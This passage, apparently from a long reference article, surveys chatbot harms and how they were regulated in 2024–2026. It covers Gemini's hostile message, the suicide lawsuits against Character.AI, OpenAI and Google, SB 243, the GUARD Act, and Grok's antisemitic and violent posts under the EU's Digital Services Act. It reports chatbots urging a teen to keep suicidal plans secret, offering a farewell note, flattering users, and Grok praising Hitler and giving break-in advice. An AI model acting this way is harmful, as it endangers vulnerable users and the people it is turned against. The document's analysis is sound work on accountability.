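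That is impressive for such a small test, though a tenfold error could still be the difference between ten hostile messages a day and a hundred. Their experiments concerned behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, not unprovoked abuse, and they assumed that the test requests resembled those in real use. The method could help a company look for failures like Gemini's, but the paper does not estimate how common those are.

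Reddy's transcript proves that Gemini could write such a message, so it refutes any claim that its safeguards always worked. Estimating how often this happened would require the number of hostile replies and the total number of replies. Finding out whether the problem was getting worse would require measuring that rate at two times. A growing number of news reports would not be enough, because the number of hostile messages can rise as more people use chatbots, even while the rate falls.

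### Measured rates in 2025 and 2026

No company appears to have published a rate of hostile replies in ordinary use, even though research on hostile conversations has grown. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026), one of the largest recent counts, measured users' hostility toward chatbots in 777,453 English conversations from 2023 with 25 models. Two automatic detectors flagged 3.0% of the users' messages as possible harassment or coercion of the chatbot. After correcting for false alarms, the researchers put the figure at 0.90%.

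They warn that even the corrected figure does not apply to chatbots in general, because the conversations came mainly from a website where people test and compare models. One detector, a standard content filter, often flagged requests for toxic text that were not attacks on the chatbot. A count of hostile chatbot replies made with such a filter could similarly include a villain's lines in a story the user had requested.

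Automatic measures can also miss hostility. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examined replies by Robert, a chatbot in China, with a Google tool that scores text for toxicity and insult. The average scores were consistently low, yet some users found Robert's replies mocking or uncomfortable. Robert sometimes took a light-hearted tone with people who had mentioned self-harm. An average is also a poor measure of rare failures, since one message like the one Reddy received would barely change it among millions of polite replies.

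### Calls for transparency

Tom's Guide concluded that Google would need "a commitment to transparency" as well as technical fixes to restore confidence. Mukherjee, in *'Please die'*, presented Reddy as calling for more oversight of AI, although Reddy's quoted remarks to CBS News were about liability. TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* was more cautious and argued that companies have to balance stricter safeguards against the usefulness of their chatbots. Without knowing how often Gemini produced such replies, it is hard to say whether Google had balanced the two badly.

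Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author, used the case to support much stronger demands: a regulatory agency, stress tests before release, continuous monitoring and public reporting of all adverse effects. They admit that their evidence is anecdotal. They also write that the chatbot "agreed" with a student that he was a burden on society, but Reddy had said nothing like that.

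The mistake weakens their main argument, that chatbots are dangerous because they validate whatever people tell them. Gemini's message was a different kind of failure, and training a chatbot to agree less might not have prevented it. Their case for monitoring is less affected, because monitoring could detect failures that nobody had predicted.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of what companies tell investors about AI, opens with the Gemini message. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered this type of risk both before and after the message to Reddy. But Alphabet's warnings about AI are often general, such as the statement that its efforts "may give rise to risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies". A reader learns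 from this that harmful content is possible, which Reddy's transcript shows more vividly, but not how often it occurs.

Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings. The researchers argue that companies should disclose harms that affect the public even when these don't threaten profits, or that authorities should be able to make such harms costly through fines. Their finding supports the complaint that outsiders depend heavily on users like the Reddys to publish what happened. It doesn't show how often chatbots give hostile replies, and neither would a longer list of incidents. Companies would have to report how many replies they had checked, how they chose them, and how many were hostile.

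## Chatbots accused of encouraging self-harm and violence

Vidhay Reddy received one hostile message from Gemini while doing homework. In the cases that have most directly produced new laws, the user talked with a chatbot repeatedly over weeks or months, and the chatbot's tone was usually kind. Families have sued Character.AI, OpenAI and Google over such conversations, most of which were followed by a suicide. By December 2026, several suits had settled and the rest were pending. No court is known to have found after a trial that a chatbot caused a death.

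### Two suits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, from Florida, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where both founders had worked. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversation with a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

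In the published messages, when Sewell wrote about killing himself, the chatbot at one point told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself. In another exchange, which Garcia's lawyers quote, he doubted whether his plan would work, and the chatbot replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. In their last conversation, it asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". He asked what would happen if he came home right away, and it urged him to do so. These last messages do not mention death, and a model continuing a love story might write the same thing to someone who really was on his way home. Garcia argued that Sewell, after months of role-play, took them as an invitation to die.

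She alleged that the company had offered children an untested product without adequate safeguards. Character.AI said that users can edit a character's replies, and that Sewell had rewritten some replies to make them more sexually explicit. If so, a saved conversation is not a reliable record of what the model wrote, and only the company's logs could show who wrote which line. In court, though, the company relied mainly on a free-speech defence.

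Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. One had a 17-year-old autistic son who complained to a chatbot that his parents limited his screen time. It replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and that it had "no hope for your parents". In a screenshot of the exchange, the chatbot sympathizes with such killings but does not tell him to commit one. The parents also alleged that chatbots on the site had introduced their son to self-harm and turned him against his family, and that he had become violent at home. Character.AI declined to discuss the suit but said it was building a more restricted model for teenagers.

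The company agreed to settle five cases in early 2026, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, lists settlements in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, so the Texas litigation was apparently included. The settlements spared the families a trial, but no jury will now compare the company's logs with the complaints.

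The suits still led Character.AI to add pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and, in late 2025, to stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company filed for bankruptcy on 13 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology.

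### Raine and Gavalas

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died by suicide in April 2025, after about seven months of conversations. His parents sued OpenAI that August and quoted many of the messages in their complaint. When Adam thought of leaving a sign for his family to notice, ChatGPT urged him not to and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". It also gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a farewell note. The parents allege that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide to keep people using the product. They also allege that the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversation.

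OpenAI answered in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company also said he had misused the product.

These accounts can both be accurate. Seven months of messages can contain a hundred referrals to a helpline as well as a plea for secrecy, and each side has chosen the passages that support its case. OpenAI filed the full logs under seal, so the public cannot check in what order the two kinds of message appeared. The order matters because a referral does little good if the next message undermines it. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, much as Microsoft had said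 of Bing.

Adam's case has not gone to trial. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge agreed to group 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. A document from the Superior Court of California (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, that the families' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

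Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini convinced his son that it was his sentient wife, that he had to free her and that federal agents were pursuing him. According to the complaint, Gemini also sent him to a place near Miami International Airport to stage an attack, which did not happen because the truck he was waiting for never arrived. Google has said that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times, and that its models are not perfect. No ruling on the merits is publicly known.

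If the complaint is accurate, the Gavalas case comes closest to Roose's fear that a chatbot would persuade someone to do something destructive. It also shows why it may achieve little for a chatbot to tell users that it is an AI. Gavalas allegedly believed that Gemini was a conscious AI, so being told it was an AI would not have contradicted his delusion.

### How encouragement differs from a threat

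Google could have caught Gemini's message to Reddy with a fairly simple filter, because "Please die" is alarming by itself. A filter that checks one message at a time is much less likely to catch "come home to me", which is harmful only because of what Sewell had written earlier. The Texas chatbot's remark would also score low on a test for insults, at least those aimed at the reader. A safeguard against this kind of output has to consider the whole conversation, and perhaps earlier conversations too.

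Users also react differently to encouragement than to abuse. Reddy's family published the message that had frightened him, but a teenager who feels understood has little reason to show anyone the chat. In several cases, the family found it only after the user had died. Incident counts based on public complaints will therefore probably miss more encouragement than abuse.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Fine-tuning on human ratings can strengthen it, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The Raine and Texas conversations fit this pattern well, and they also fit the drift that Lu and colleagues observed when conversations turned to emotional troubles.

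Chatbots' tendency to agree with users doesn't fully explain these cases. Gavalas's father alleges in his complaint that Gemini endorsed his son's beliefs and also gave him missions. Sewell's chatbot sometimes objected when he talked of suicide, but it did so in character, as a lover who could not bear to lose him. Training the model to disagree more often might not have helped Sewell, because his attachment to the character was part of the problem.

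### Why causation is hard to prove

A family suing over a death has to show that the chatbot contributed to it, which means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Many people who talk to chatbots about suicide were already at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is

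0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

Chatbots have so many users that some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on them. A disturbing conversation before a death therefore does not by itself show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Chatbots might even lower it, if enough users follow their advice to call a helpline. No company has published figures that would settle this, and researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages suicide.

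An individual suit does not depend on the overall rate. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the only one. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are therefore a weaker defence than they seem. They make it harder to know whether he would have lived without ChatGPT, but he had told ChatGPT about them, which made the danger easier to foresee. The messages about secrecy may be the parents' best evidence on causation, because if he would otherwise have let his family notice, ChatGPT removed a specific chance for them to save him.

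When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the harm also involves the user's crime. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI because the gunman had consulted ChatGPT. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan.

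The growing number of lawsuits is weak evidence of a growing danger. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The eight suits therefore provide little more evidence about chatbots than one would. Many of the accusations also resemble those the states had just settled with Meta over social media.

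A legislature needs less proof than a jury because it can require a safeguard without deciding why a particular person died. It only has to be satisfied that chatbots sometimes encourage suicide and that the safeguard would probably help. The transcripts are good evidence that chatbots sometimes encourage suicide, even where it is uncertain whether the encouragement caused a death.

### The free-speech defence in Garcia

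Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, arguing that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In its motion, quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the company said courts had long rejected suits over media content, including speech that "allegedly caused a minor to commit suicide or homicide". It compared its chatbots with music and games. It also invoked its users' right to receive speech, since Garcia wanted a court order that would change what the chatbots could say to everyone.

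On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the suit proceed, though Legal Newsline reports that she dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open. She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, according to a report carried by Middle Tennessee State University, so news stories that said she had denied chatbots all constitutional protection overstated the ruling.

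Conway also treated the app as a product, which allowed Garcia to sue over defects. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Conway limited these claims to defects arising from the app's design, not from the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check is clearly design and the sentence about coming home is clearly expression, but a character built to profess love to whoever talks to it is somewhere between the two. Much of Garcia's case concerned that kind of character.

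Google also remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that Google employees had warned in 2021 that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's text, and Conway found this enough to infer that Google knew the product was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that a judge at this stage cannot consider any later efforts to correct the problem.

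 The settlement then ended the case before anyone could present such evidence.

Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression calls Conway's analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and filed a brief in June 2025 supporting an immediate appeal. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". Their concern is reasonable, because if a chatbot's words were not speech, a government could forbid chatbots from criticising it.

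The company's comparison with music has a weakness. A songwriter releases the same song to everybody and hears nothing back, whereas Sewell had told the chatbot about his plan before it replied. Conway could have accepted that the output was speech and still let the suit proceed, as courts do with defamation. Garcia settled, so no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning in that case. Her opinion does not bind other judges.

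### Parents, the FTC and California

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies included Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The FTC asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. These questions cover the same issues as Garcia's allegation that the product was untested and designed to hold children's attention. The FTC was conducting a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published its findings.

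Five days later, Garcia, Matthew Raine (Adam's father) and the mother from the Texas case testified to a Senate subcommittee. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) criticised design choices such as a memory that builds "a psychiatric profile of our kids". The Texas mother said that Character.AI had tried to force her family into private arbitration and to cap its liability at $100. Keeping such disputes out of court also keeps the company's records from public view.

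California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to keep sexual material from them. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

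The protocol addresses the allegation that Character.AI let Sewell discuss suicide without effective intervention. It might have helped Adam less, because OpenAI says ChatGPT referred him to help more than a hundred times. From July 2027, operators must report the number of crisis referrals to the state each year. That number would include referrals like Adam's, but it would not reflect what ChatGPT wrote between them.

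### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would ban minors from using AI companions, require age checks, and make it a crime to offer chatbots that sexually exploit minors or push them towards suicide or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) shows the original text beside the committee's version, which differs in ways that matter for the cases above.

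| | Original bill, October 2025 | Committee version, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of nearly all general chatbots | Users of AI companions |
| Offence concerning suicide and violence | Offering a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" them, whatever the user's age | Offering a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit them |
| Maximum fine per offence | $100,000 | $250,000 |
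| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |

Both versions apply only if the company knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it. The committee's offence would not cover Gavalas's case, because he was an adult. It might not cover the Texas chatbot's remark either, because expressing sympathy for children who kill their parents could count as encouraging a killing but is hard to describe as soliciting one. The narrower wording is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, but it does not cover some of the warm, agreeable output that prompted the bill.

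Supporters of the GUARD Act have described the evidence as stronger than it is. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office, refers to children who died or harmed themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots", which no court had established. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, likewise attributes suicide and deadly violence to the companies' "dangerously designed products". The case for the bill could rest on the more modest claim that the safeguards failed.

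The full Senate is not known to have voted on the GUARD Act by early December 2026. Congress also has competing proposals. In August another Senate committee approved four child-safety bills, some of which cover chatbots, and the House had already passed a package that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### A duty of care and the prosecutors' letters

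On 30 November 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for a broader rule in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). It wants Congress to impose a duty of care requiring chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would also have to test their products for such harm and publish the results. The testing requirement responds to the allegation that companies released chatbots without testing them. The group notes that no federal law specifically requires such tests.

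The best evidence for a general duty is an October 2026 evaluation by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Unlike a lawsuit, this kind of test can be repeated after the chatbot is fixed, but it measures what the chatbot writes, not what happens to the teenager. A general duty would also leave courts to decide which precautions were reasonable, whereas SB 243 specifies some of what companies must do.

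Prosecutors made more specific demands on 3 December. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes letters from 21 prosecutors to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. In the letters, which have no legal force, the prosecutors ask for chatbots to refuse to give information that would facilitate gun violence, and to enter a "crisis protocol" when someone shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent. They also want companies to have people review high-risk conversations, to refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams, and to publish and audit their firearm policies.

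Users could not cancel the crisis protocol by calling the conversation role-play. This rule addresses the allegation that Adam obtained information by presenting his questions as fiction. The protocol might occasionally end a novelist's conversation, which seems a small drawback. The demand for referrals responds to the decision not to alert police before Tumbler Ridge, but referrals are harder to get right. If OpenAI reported everyone in its estimate of suicidal users, the authorities would receive more than a million reports a week, and people might stop confiding in chatbots or anyone else online. The prosecutors ask for referrals only for serious threats, but Tumbler Ridge shows that employees can disagree about which threats are serious.

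### Privacy, age checks and overreach

Age checks are the most disputed part of these proposals, because a company cannot identify minors without checking adults too. Someone who wants to discuss an illness or an abusive marriage may be unwilling to show identification first. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil-liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language overly broad. The committee's version limits the checks to AI companions and requires companies to protect the data and delete it when they no longer need it. But its definition of an AI companion can include a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship while users make "emotional disclosures", so it might still cover ChatGPT.

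*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a less intrusive method. Parents would mark a phone or computer as a child's, and the device would pass that signal to apps, so no one would have to show a document to a chatbot company. However, the system is optional and depends on parents knowing about the danger to their child. Adam's parents learned about his conversations only after he died. A device setting could still work alongside other rules, and Ambrose also supports specific safeguards for children who express suicidal thoughts.

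Bans raise a different objection, that they deprive children of useful tools. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would amount to a total ban on such chatbots for minors. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) makes a related complaint about a federal bill centred on parental controls. Supporters of a ban can reply that Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors without closing its service to them. Even so, a ban could put some children at risk, since they may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

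Companies also object that they will struggle to comply with different rules in every state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. A single federal standard would be simpler, but the GUARD Act would leave stronger state laws in place. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies have sought wording in state bills that would exempt some of their main products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants would cover ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used, and Gemini, which Jonathan Gavalas used.

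## Grok's abusive posts on X, 2025 and 2026

In the suicide cases, families often discovered the conversations only after a death, whereas Grok's most notorious statements were public. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted them on X (formerly Twitter), which Musk also owns. Anyone on X can tag "@grok" in a post, and Grok's account publishes a reply (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*).

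A user can get Grok to insult somebody else publicly on X. Grok's replies also draw on earlier posts in the thread, which may come from people hoping for an outrageous reply. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted on the same network in 2016, but Microsoft did not own the network. Elon Musk's companies write Grok's instructions, run the site that publishes its replies and employ the moderators who can remove them.

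### Unrequested claims about South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to dozens of unrelated posts. One reply, described in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), was to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often made similar claims.

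xAI's explanation, which Gizmodo quotes, was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Shortly after the May episode, Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI did not make clear whether the same change was responsible.

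The baseball podcast had not provoked Grok. An inserted instruction would explain why one subject kept appearing in answers about unrelated things, so xAI was probably right about the mechanism. But "unauthorized" only means that someone broke the company's procedures. Neowin (2025) reports that xAI did not disclose who had made the change. Without a name or a motive, outsiders could not tell whether it was a prank or an attempt to please the owner.

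Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Neowin wrongly called xAI the first leading AI company to publish such prompts; *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* names Anthropic as another company that did.

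### Antisemitic and violent posts, July 2025

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" in an answer about political violence, and promised to fix it. In early July xAI added an instruction to the published prompt that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The prompt also included an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that editing a system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full model update.

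On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, published antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", after a robot Hitler in a 1992 video game. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. xAI stopped Grok's replies that evening and began deleting posts.

Other X users also got Grok to describe someone breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer and political commentator in Minneapolis, and raping him. Grok gave one of them practical advice on getting in. These posts were visible to everyone on X, including people who disliked Stancil, whereas Bing's threats had mostly reached the person they were aimed at. Stancil invited lawyers to sue X and use discovery to find out why Grok had started publishing such posts. He is not known to have filed a suit.

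Four days later, xAI apologised and published an unusually detailed explanation. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. It blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

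That mechanism is plausible, because an instruction to match the tone of an extremist thread makes an extremist reply more likely. But xAI released no results from its ablations, whereas researchers who study hostile personas normally publish enough for others to repeat their experiments.

### Accident, exploit or the owner's choices

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That explanation fits the posts about Stancil, which users had requested, but not the unprompted references to Nazis. It is a weak defence even for the Stancil posts, since by xAI's own account Grok was compliant partly because xAI had instructed it to match the user's tone.

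The explanation that Grok's antisemitic posts were an accident caused by a faulty update does not account for earlier ones. TechCrunch reported on 6 July, the day before the update, that Grok was already telling users that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood. Those replies were much milder than its later praise for Hitler, so the update may well explain the escalation.

The change to the published prompt came earlier and is a plausible cause of the posts, but it was probably not enough by itself. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reports that the line permitting politically incorrect claims disappeared from GitHub late on 8 July. xAI did not include that line among the three it blamed, although deleting it suggests that somebody there was worried about it. Grok 4, which xAI launched the next day, also had such a line in its prompt and did not immediately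 produce similar posts.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, offered a different theory while the episode was still going on. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, she suggested that xAI had quietly begun using Grok 4, and that a real repair would probably require retraining it. If so, xAI was wrong to say that the model had nothing to do with the posts. The posts stopped without any announced retraining, which counts against her theory. But xAI had also said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted it, and a filter would hide the problem whether it came from the instructions or the model.

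Someone with access to the models could fairly easily settle whether xAI's account is correct by giving the same threads to the old and new models, with and without each instruction, and counting the hostile replies. xAI presumably did part of this in its ablations. Even if the results confirmed its account, the model would still be partly responsible, since a well-trained chatbot should not praise Hitler just because it was told to "reflect the tone of the post".

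There is better evidence that xAI deliberately changed Grok's politics. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok the same questions, and The Decoder reports that by 11 July the company's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. After Musk's complaint about political violence, Grok's answer changed to associate the left with more violent incidents. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so Musk's control was far from complete.

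Grok 4 also sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions, without being instructed to, before answering questions about contentious subjects. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025), the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions, so it looked up what its maker, xAI, or Musk might have said. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that name as its answer. Coverage of Bing's hostility may have influenced Bing's later replies in the same way.

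None of this shows that Musk wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and the episode did xAI considerable harm. Most likely, the company chose to make Grok less restrained, then made an engineering mistake that caused it to copy the worst threads on X, and users took advantage. If so, the update of 7 July was an accident, but xAI chose to do the things that made it so damaging. xAI had also written the old instructions, even if it no longer meant to use them.

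### What the published prompts revealed

xAI's decision to publish its prompts was useful. Because the "politically incorrect" line was public, Hansen could point to it on 8 July, and outsiders could see when xAI deleted it. They did not have to trick the chatbot into reciting its instructions, as Kevin Liu had done with Bing, or wonder whether it had made them up.

The published prompts did not show the causes that xAI gave for the two worst episodes. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found no evidence of the May tampering in the files that xAI published afterwards. In July, Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people who are politically correct and found that it had never been there. xAI said the instructions had come in through separate code, which a file on GitHub would not necessarily include, so the line's absence doesn't prove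 that the company invented it. But it does mean that people who read the published prompt on 8 July were not seeing all of Grok's instructions.

Willison noticed that xAI was updating the files by hand, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. That would help only if xAI published the complete text that the model receives, including anything other software adds. A copy of the file that developers edit could be up to date and still omit important instructions.

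Nobody could have learned from a system prompt why Grok 4 looked up Musk's views, because that behaviour came from the model. An instruction's effects are also hard to predict without testing. Before 8 July, someone who read the instruction about politically incorrect claims might reasonably have expected rude political opinions, but not praise for Hitler.

xAI's other promises from May had mixed results. The review of prompt changes evidently did not cover the code that restored the old instructions. The company says its staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. But 16 hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so the update stayed active for at least three hours after they had noticed. On a public network, that is a long time.

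### Turkey, Poland and Washington

Turkey reacted first, when a court in Ankara ordered a block on 9 July on Grok posts that had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others. Maginative (2025) describes the block as covering some of Grok's content, so it was not a ban on the chatbot. The order shows how quickly a state can act against a chatbot's speech, but it is a poor model for other countries because insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, and prosecutors use that law against his critics.

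Poland complained to the European Commission, the EU's executive, about Grok's abuse of Polish politicians. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, argued that freedom of speech belonged to humans, not AI. Character.AI had been arguing nearly the opposite in Florida. The question was less abstract for Poland because the EU already had a law about the risks that large platforms create.

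In the United States, three members of Congress, Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Tom Suozzi and Republican Don Bacon, wrote to Musk in July to question him about the antisemitic posts. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Defense Department about its contract with xAI, worth up to $200 million, which the department had announced within a week of the posts. Neither letter required xAI to hand over its logs or test results, and no federal regulator is known to have penalised the company for Grok's July posts.

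### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, must assess each year the "systemic risks" their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

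The EU's Digital Services Act suits a chatbot like Grok better than libel law does in one respect, because the Commission does not have to show who read a post or whether it harmed them. The Commission can instead examine whether X assessed the risk and took reasonable steps to reduce it, using documents that X must produce.

On 19 September 2025, ten weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok that included questions about those posts. IT-Online reproduces the press release that mentions the request.

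The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first penalty under the DSA, for breaches unrelated to Grok. According to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026), X's paid blue check marks misled users about who was behind an account, its archive of advertisements was not transparent enough, and it did not give researchers proper access to data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted measures X had proposed to remedy breaches behind the fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

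X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, accusing the Commission of "regulatory overreach" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine. This diplomatic dispute was about check marks, and the Commission had not yet ruled on anything Grok wrote.

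### Sexualised images and the formal investigation

A formal case came only after Grok produced a different kind of output, sexualised images of real people. In late December 2025 X let people use Grok to edit pictures, and users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 images showed children. Grok posted many of these pictures as public replies on X, where the people in them could see them.

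On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the network, and whether it submitted a risk assessment before introducing the new functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The announcement's main example is sexualised images. The full press release, which IT-Online reproduces, also mentions the September questions about the antisemitic posts. The investigation's wording is broad enough to include those posts, since it covers illegal content in general and several EU countries prohibit Holocaust denial.

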